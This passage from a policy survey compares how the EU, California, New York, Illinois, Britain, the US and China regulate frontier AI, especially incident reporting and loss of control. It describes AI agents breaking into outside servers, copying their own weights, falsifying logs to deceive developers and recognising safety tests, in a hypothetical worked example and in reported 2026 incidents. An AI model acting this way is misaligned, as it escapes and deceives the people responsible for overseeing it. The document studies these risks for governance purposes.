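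The company then explains its decision in a Model Report, which it gives to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. It can take up to 15 more working days if the Office trusts its good faith and has received an interim version. The report must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. This is close to what safety engineers call a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company must also explain how it intends the model to behave and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, so that officials can check its interpretation of the results. It normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models. It publishes only a summary of the report, and does so only when publication is necessary to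 assess or reduce the risks.

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents. Their deadlines run from the time the company learns that its model was involved:

- **Two days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid.
- **Five days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyber-attacks and a model's copying its own weights out of secure storage.
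- **Ten days** for a death.
- **Fifteen days** for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

A "near miss" is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but the company must watch for patterns in them and may have to revise its Model Report because of one.

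### Signatories and enforcement

By August 2025 more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and find another way to show that it does. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

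The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, as DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out. The Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to reduce a risk. As a last resort, the Commission can restrict a model or order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

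These powers are much stronger than those of Britain's institute. Whether the Commission will use them against a large American company depends on politics as well as law.

### California's SB 1047

Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its legislature can regulate the industry almost as effectively as a national parliament. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill's sponsors included the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the group that had organised the extinction statement.

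The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 calculations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyber-attack, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing them. The bill also required yearly independent audits and gave developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. A model doing something that no user had asked for would have counted as an incident, even if nobody was injured, provided that it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

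The bill split the founders of modern machine learning. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio supported it, as did Stuart Russell, while Yann LeCun opposed it. Musk also supported it, and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged the governor to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several venture capital firms opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Opponents argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models, discourage companies from publishing model weights, and interfere in a matter that should be left to the federal government.

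As concessions, Wiener dropped a proposed new state agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of these changes, then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill in August by large majorities.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He agreed, however, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The message may not contain all of his reasons, since opponents had lobbied hard and his first objection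 would support a wider law at least as well as a veto.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, helped lead the group. But its June 2025 report, quoted in a California Legislature analysis, found growing evidence for severe risks including "loss of control". Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. "This legislation strikes that balance," he said, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The law took effect in January 2026.

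SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations, published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protections. It dropped the duty of reasonable care, the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, the shutdown requirement and the audits. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an intermediate draft would have made developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down. The final version dropped that requirement too. SB 1047 would have made the state a judge of whether a model was safe enough to release, while SB 53 leaves that judgement to companies and mainly requires them to tell the state, and partly the public, how they make it.

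*California SB 53* (2025, full text in AGORA) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will get around their oversight. A developer that breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident or makes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty lets California enforce the kind of promises that companies made at Seoul, where they agreed to publish such frameworks but faced no penalty for breaking them.

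A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

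A "critical safety incident", which the developer must report, is any of the following:

- someone's gaining access to a model's weights, altering them or removing them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's deceiving its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

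The third of these writes the researchers' worry into law, but it applies only after somebody has been hurt. This limit was deliberate. According to another analysis by the California Legislature, amendments had narrowed some types of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Only the fourth requires no actual harm, and it comes closest to what an alignment researcher would want to know.

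The Californian law also doesn't define loss of control. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the term now appears in SB 53, the European Code and a bill in the US Senate, although policymakers have no shared and practical understanding of what it means. The European drafters at least provide a test, which is whether people can still direct, modify or shut down the model, but a Californian company has to supply its own.

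### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The original version was closer to SB 1047 and would have required large developers to put safeguards in place to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

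Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that they replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They removed the duty to prevent unreasonable risk and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. The definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, match California's.

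New York kept some differences from California's law. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has happened, whereas California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the companies, will oversee the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks that the two states require identical, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. A New York regulator could use this wording to challenge a vague framework.

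Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Before the vote, NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as "one of the most important issues"* (2026) quoted a supporter from the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, who wanted "rules of the road" for AI. The bill, which had Republican leaders among its sponsors, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

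The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an independent audit, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor once a year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents and must judge whether the company has substantially complied and whether its internal controls work. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Skipping the audit is itself a violation, and the fines are the same as New York's.

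All three laws reach beyond their states because they apply to any developer whose models people there can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models now pass the threshold of 10^26 calculations, but the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The federal government has tried to override state laws of this kind, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

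### A worked example

Suppose a developer is testing a new agent's programming skills on a closed network. The agent finds a badly configured internet connection, guesses a password and enters another company's server, where it reads some files. Engineers notice the next morning and stop it. Nobody is injured, and repairs cost a few thousand dollars. The British institute's accident of July 2026 was similar. Assume the developer is large enough for all the laws to apply, sells its models in Europe and has signed the Code.

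| Regime | Must the developer report it? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | 5 days |
| California | No, unless the agent also deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | No, with the same exception | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
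| Illinois, from January 2027 | No, with the same exception | State emergency agency and attorney general | 72 hours |
| Britain | No AI law requires it | None | None |

Under European law, the answer depends on what counts as "serious". Entering a server without permission is a cyber-attack in the ordinary sense, and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle, including testing. The developer could still argue that such a small breach was only a near miss. A company that had not signed the Code would have a stronger argument, because the Act's general definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to infrastructure and similar harms but does not mention cybersecurity breaches.

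Under the three states' laws, the agent has plainly left its developer's control, but it has caused no death or bodily injury, and the damage is nowhere near $1 billion. If it had only used the open connection, the developer would have nothing to report. If it had also falsified its activity log to hide the intrusion from the engineers, the developer might have to report the deception. That would depend on two conditions: the test was not designed to provoke such deception, and the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A test of programming skill meets the first condition. The company is the first to judge the second, and if it would prefer not to report, it can find reasons to conclude that the condition is not met.

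Now suppose the agent copies its own weights to the other company's server. Alignment researchers have long feared this because a copy could keep running after the original stops. In Europe, the Code explicitly lists this, and the five-day deadline applies. In the American states, the copying makes no difference unless it leads to injury or catastrophic damage, or the agent deceived its developer. Under SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act, the company might have had to report the incident even without the copying, because both bills covered unrequested behaviour by a model if it showed an increased risk of critical harm.

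American officials could still learn of the episode indirectly. A large developer must send California a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and a careful company would mention the escape there. An employee who works on such risks could also tell the attorney general, and the company could not legally retaliate if the employee reasonably believed that the company's conduct posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the files contained personal data, the company that owned the server might have to report a data breach under ordinary privacy law, but it might not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

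### Speculative risks and present harms

Opponents of these laws argue that legislators should not burden an industry because of disasters that have never happened. Defenders of California's SB 53 can reply that its burden is light. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the law mostly makes this practice compulsory and more uniform. This is a good answer to complaints about cost, but it also means that the law requires little new from careful companies.

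The European drafters, Samwald and colleagues, invoke the precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious risk before the science is settled. Acting early is one side of the evidence dilemma that Bengio's team had described a few months earlier. Incident reports are an easy way to reduce the dilemma because they provide the missing evidence.

Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes. The American states gave up much of this benefit by requiring reports, in most cases, only after actual harm. There is a case for the narrower rule, because agents already do small unauthorised things every day, and thousands of trivial reports could bury the few that matter. But a legislature could avoid that problem without waiting for harm, for example by requiring reports only when an agent enters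 someone else's system.

Other critics think the laws address the wrong harms. The Legal Examiner describes lawsuits accusing an insurer of using an algorithm to deny medical claims, and an employer of using layoff software that picked out workers who had taken medical or family leave. It notes that the Illinois reporting duty covers neither case. That is correct, and civil society groups made the same complaint at Bletchley. But the plaintiffs in the employment case are relying on existing discrimination and labour laws, whereas no earlier law gave a state official any right to know that a model had evaded its developer. The European Code covers more of the critics' concerns, since signatories must at least consider risks to privacy, non-discrimination and other fundamental rights when they identify systemic risks.

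### Paperwork and verification

Another objection is that the laws reward companies for writing good documents. A developer in California can promise very little in its framework and still comply fully. Promising little may even be safer, because the state can fine a company that breaks a specific commitment but not one that wrote only that it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues found similar phrases throughout the companies' frameworks before SB 53 took effect.

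In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), lawyers at Cooley present the Illinois audit as the remedy, describing a move from documents that developers write about themselves to "independent verification". An auditor with access to unredacted material could discover much more easily than the public that a company had skipped a promised test. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and followed its framework, and need not test the model or judge whether the framework was good.

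The European regime goes further in this respect. Signatories must keep their frameworks at the state of the art, give independent evaluators access to their models, and supply the AI Office with evidence it can examine. The Office can also run its own tests. But state-of-the-art alignment testing still relies on methods that a model may be able to recognize as tests, so a company could comply fully with the Code and still misjudge its model.

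For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million (0.01% of revenue), while the European maximum is $300 million (3%). A Californian fine would hurt such a company mainly through bad publicity, but the public may not hear about most incidents because incident reports are exempt from all three states' public records laws. California will publish its first anonymised summary of these reports in 2027.

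### Britain without a frontier law

Britain began testing frontier models before any of these laws was in force, and has never passed one of its own. The Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit accepted in February 2024 that every country would eventually need legislation, but only once the risks were better understood. Labour promised in its manifesto that summer to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, Labour repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for Parliament, but announced no bill.

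In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that within a year a law would make AI companies' voluntary agreements on testing binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill. Ministers did not want to drive away investment or move too far from the new Trump administration on AI policy, and a bitter dispute over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work made any AI bill harder to pass.

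Britain therefore still follows the choice it made in 2023, although the governing party has changed and both main parties have accepted the case for legislation in principle. In October 2026 the institute said it was not seeking mandatory requirements for developers. Supporters of this approach can argue that Britain has learned more about frontier models through cooperation than most governments have through law, and that SB 53 would not have given it any right to test them. The comparison with the EU is less favourable to Britain, because the Commission can fine a company that sells a model there and refuses to let the AI Office evaluate it, while the British government can only repeat its request.

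## The federal government in Washington and the Chinese state

Neither the United States nor China has a national law like California's SB 53 or the EU's AI Act, but officials in both countries have written about AI systems that escape human control. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The US government took up the concern about control in 2023, set most of it aside in 2025 and returned to parts of it in autumn 2026. The Chinese government has called for "controllable" AI since 2017, though the word does not mean the same as "aligned".

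### A hearing and an executive order

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman answered the question about jobs. After another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

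Altman wanted a new agency to license the most capable models. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed licensing and preferred rules for risky uses of AI, as in the EU's original draft. In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, proposed a licensing body much like the one Altman had described, but Congress did not create it.

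President Joe Biden acted without Congress by signing an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Developers training a model with more than 10^26 calculations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. California's legislators later used the same threshold.

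The order defined the models of concern partly by the dangers they might pose. It gave three examples: help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyber-attacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception. The last of these had been a concern of alignment researchers and was now part of a legal definition. The order required developers to report but set no standard that a model had to meet. Most of it dealt with other matters, such as civil rights, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. Any president can cancel a predecessor's order, and Donald Trump cancelled Biden's on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

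### The AI Action Plan

Three days later Trump ordered officials to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". JD Vance spoke in Paris in February, and the White House published the plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025. Officials recommended more than 90 actions, most of them meant to speed up data centre construction, AI adoption and exports of American technology.

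A short section of the plan nevertheless concerns "interpretability, control, and robustness". Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour. Officials conceded that these workings are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. They asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a programme on all three subjects with the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Science Foundation. They also proposed a hackathon in which academics would search AI systems for weaknesses.

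Alignment researchers had been asking for nearly the same research, but to prevent AI systems from working against the people in charge of them. The White House argued that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake, and that the research would let soldiers rely on them. If the research falls behind, a government that wants more usable systems has reason to spend more, but not to slow down as it might if it feared losing control. Officials also used "alignment" in their own sense when they asked the testing centre to examine Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

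Some members of Congress remained concerned about loss of control. In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for testing, including for loss of control.

### Attempts to override the states

While Congress passed no law on frontier AI, the administration and its allies tried to stop the states from passing their own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in a large budget bill. Supporters argued that companies could not comply with fifty different sets of rules and would lose ground to China. Opponents in both parties objected that Congress offered nothing to replace the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban.

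On 11 December 2025 Trump tried again to block state AI laws, this time with an executive order. He told the attorney general to set up a group to challenge the laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override them. Only Congress or a court can cancel a state law, so the order could not do so by itself. The threat had limited effect. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its own law in 2026 with Republican support.

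### Washington in the autumn of 2026

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He was due to meet Xi Jinping at the White House ten days later. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi's own remarks suggest otherwise, since he used the meeting to urge safeguards on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

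On 29 September Trump ordered the federal government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. According to *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television, he said that "artificial" implies something fake. The American government now uses almost the same word as Nick Bostrom's "superintelligence" for any AI system, including a chatbot that handles complaints about parcels. Readers of an official text can therefore no longer tell from the term alone whether it refers to the danger Bostrom described.

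On 4 October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump chose an intelligence chief rather than a science adviser, treating AI risk as mainly a matter of national security.

Trump also became more willing to talk about limits. Reuters reported in early November that he had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On 19 November he told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The same day he told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good but had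 not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

In nine weeks, Trump went from dismissing the risk to accepting that somebody should manage it, but not that the law should require companies to do anything specific.

### Chinese plans and rules

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan mainly aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way, and for initial laws, ethical norms and safety assessments by 2025. In 2021 an expert committee under the science ministry wrote ethical norms that give people the right to stop an AI system at any time and require that AI always remain under human control. Xi Jinping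 has repeated the phrase about human control ever since, including in the Global AI Governance Initiative he announced in October 2023.

Since August 2023, binding Chinese rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the public in China to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. Chinese regulators gained real power over AI companies before the EU did, but they have used it largely to govern what chatbots tell people.

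In September 2024, a national standards committee under the internet regulator addressed loss of control more directly in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The framework lists many risks, including biased data, cyber-attacks and help with weapons. More starkly than almost all earlier government documents, it also describes a possible future in which AI systems acquire outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from people.

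The committee published a revised framework in September 2025. It made preventing loss of control a guiding principle, whereas the first version had only listed loss of control near the end of its catalogue. It also recommended ways for people to halt a system in an emergency. Neither version is legally binding, but Chinese regulators often turn such guidance into technical standards, so it is a better indication of future policy than a speech would be.

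### What "controllable" means

In Chinese, a technology is "controllable", or *kekong*, if the people in charge can supervise it and stop it. Chinese engineers have another word for alignment, *duiqi*, which describes whether the system's own goals match what people intend. A cleaning robot that covers its camera to raise its score is misaligned, but it is still controllable if its owner can see this and always switch it off. A robot that cleans exactly as its owner wishes but has no off switch is aligned but not controllable.

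Officials also use "controllable" for things that have little to do with either situation. In the common phrase "independent and controllable", it means that China does not rely on foreign suppliers who could cut off its access to goods such as advanced chips. To a censor, a chatbot that repeats forbidden political opinions is out of control, even if its user asked for them. The word *anquan*, which English versions of Chinese policies translate as "safe", also means "secure". Foreign readers therefore cannot assume that "safe and controllable AI" in a Chinese document refers to preventing systems from resisting their operators unless the drafters say so, as the standards committee did in 2024.

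The emphasis on control also settles whose intent a system should follow, which the Bletchley Declaration left open. In China, the state expects to have the final word over both companies and machines. Some alignment researchers would still welcome part of the Chinese approach, because a reliable off switch is useful even when nobody is sure what a system's goals are. But control and alignment become hard to separate as systems grow more capable, since a system with unintended goals may learn to defeat the supervision that control depends on.

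### Dialogues between scientists

Chinese and Western researchers had meanwhile been meeting to look for common ground. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house in Oxfordshire. Western participants have included Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton. The leading Chinese participant is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who, like Bengio and Hinton, has won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

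At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber-attacks on its own, or be able to mislead its designers or regulators about how close it is to doing any of these things. In Venice that September, they warned that a loss of control could be catastrophic for all humanity and asked governments to prepare for emergencies together. In Shanghai in July 2025, they issued a statement on "alignment" and "human control", combining the two sides' preferred terms, and asked developers to show that their systems were safe before deploying them.

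These meetings may have influenced Chinese policy. The Beijing red lines on copying and power-seeking appeared six months before the standards committee listed similar behaviour in its framework. Xue Lan, who chairs the expert committee behind the 2021 norms, took part in the Beijing meeting. Yet the framework's drafters could have found the same ideas in published research, and they did not adopt fixed red lines. The dialogues show more clearly that leading scientists in both countries could agree on a detailed description of the danger, which their governments had not managed to do.

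### Legislation and the *Qiushi* essay

On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, by the news site ifeng. The announcement does not guarantee a general AI law, which the State Council included in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left out in 2025.

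That month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

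Sheehan's point is more about the outlet than the idea, which the standards committee had already put in its framework. Engineers and regulators read a technical framework, whereas officials throughout the party read *Qiushi* to learn which views are acceptable. The essay does not commit the government to a policy. It is also about global governance, where China wants more influence, and a grave common danger is a good argument for the international cooperation that Beijing proposes. The warning may be both sincere and useful to Chinese diplomats.

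### The incident channel

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the two presidents affirmed in Lima that November that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

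That September, CNN reported that an AI error had nearly led American forces to board a merchant ship. In China Central Television's retelling, the forces were about to act on an intelligence report that the ship was carrying nuclear material when an officer checked it and found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that the ship was Chinese and that negotiators from the two countries met in New York two days after CNN's report. The commentary suggests that the near miss led to the incident channel, though it says neither government has connected the two. The governments had already been discussing an AI dialogue since May.

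The New York talks were mainly about trade. China's commerce ministry said they included the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi then confirmed the arrangement in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical. Both establish a dialogue to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which is "by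 November 2026" in the White House version and "in November" in the Chinese one.

The texts give almost no detail on how the channel would work. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Huxiu also asks who decides that an incident is a serious threat, and whether each country may set its own threshold. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, no public statement had yet explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It is also unclear whether the channel exists yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told China Central Television that he understood it had started operating, while Huxiu described it as still a concept.

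In June 2026, China Central Television reports, an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data found a way around a security barrier and entered a government health agency's portal. It obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI apologised in September. If the server had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington would have wanted to explain quickly that a product had malfunctioned and this was not an attack, and a direct channel would have been very useful. But American officials could have explained the incident only if they knew about it, and no federal law requires a company to report one. The three state laws would usually not have required a report either, because nobody was hurt. Beijing would also have had to believe that the AI acted by itself, which a government caught spying might also claim.

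### What happened in November

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His expectations went well beyond the September texts and came close to the work of the government testing institutes, whose network does not include China.

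Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

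If so, they extended the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to military force in general. But Bessent first said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and then said it covered "major" operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small engagement. Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention a military agreement, so the only description of its content comes from the American side.

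It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place in November. The accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between two presidents, not a session in which officials compared testing methods. Either government could count that conversation as the exchange, since the September texts do not specify who should take part.

### Great-power rivalry as an explanation

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) examines why an international coalition of scientists and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over AI policy in the United States and China. Like Ahmed and colleagues, Kalish treats the AI safety community as an epistemic community. Using case studies of both countries from 2015 to 2024, Kalish concludes that the community had many of the qualities that usually make experts influential, but that great-power competition kept it from having much effect. In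 Washington, early interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a renewed concern with deploying AI for strategic advantage. The Chinese state supported ethical principles and gave some experts official roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

Events in 2025 largely fit this argument. Trump revoked Biden's order, titled his action plan *Winning the Race*, and supported overriding state laws partly on the grounds that they helped China. Even research on interpretability and control survived because it would make AI more useful to the armed forces.

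Rivalry with China was intense before and after the American change of direction, so it cannot explain the change alone. Biden imposed sweeping controls on the export of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and still signed his order on AI a year later. The party in the White House changed in January 2025, so the other pressures Kalish mentions, fragmentation and deregulation, explain the reversal better than competition with China does. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois faced the same foreign rival and still passed laws on frontier AI.

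The agreements of autumn 2026 are harder to reconcile with the thesis, since relations over technology were not improving. Huxiu notes that in September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "distillation", or training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over these restrictions as the backdrop to the talks. The two governments cooperated on AI incidents anyway. Rivals who fear each other have a particular reason to do so, because a misread accident could start a war that neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline for the same reason in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

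The thesis is more accurate about how far each government will go. Neither has limited its own companies' development of more capable models, as the signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted governments to do. Trump would accept guardrails only if they did not leave the country far behind China, and AsiaOne reports that Bessent, while defending the military agreement, said American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead.

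For China, Kalish's conclusion still describes the binding rules well, but it has fit official language less well since the 2025 framework and the *Qiushi* essay. The legislation that Beijing promised in November 2026 would be a clear test of that conclusion. If it requires Chinese developers to check whether their models can evade human control, and to hold back those that can, one of the researchers' concerns will have become law despite the rivalry. A law that mainly adds to the rules on content would support Kalish.

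## The United Nations, 2023 to 2026

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that people might lose control of AI. The Council can issue orders that bind every country, although any of its five permanent members can veto them. Its three earlier meetings on AI had dealt mostly with weapons, disinformation and unequal access to the technology. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into another company's systems, and a new UN panel of scientists had analysed what went wrong.

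### The Security Council's first three meetings

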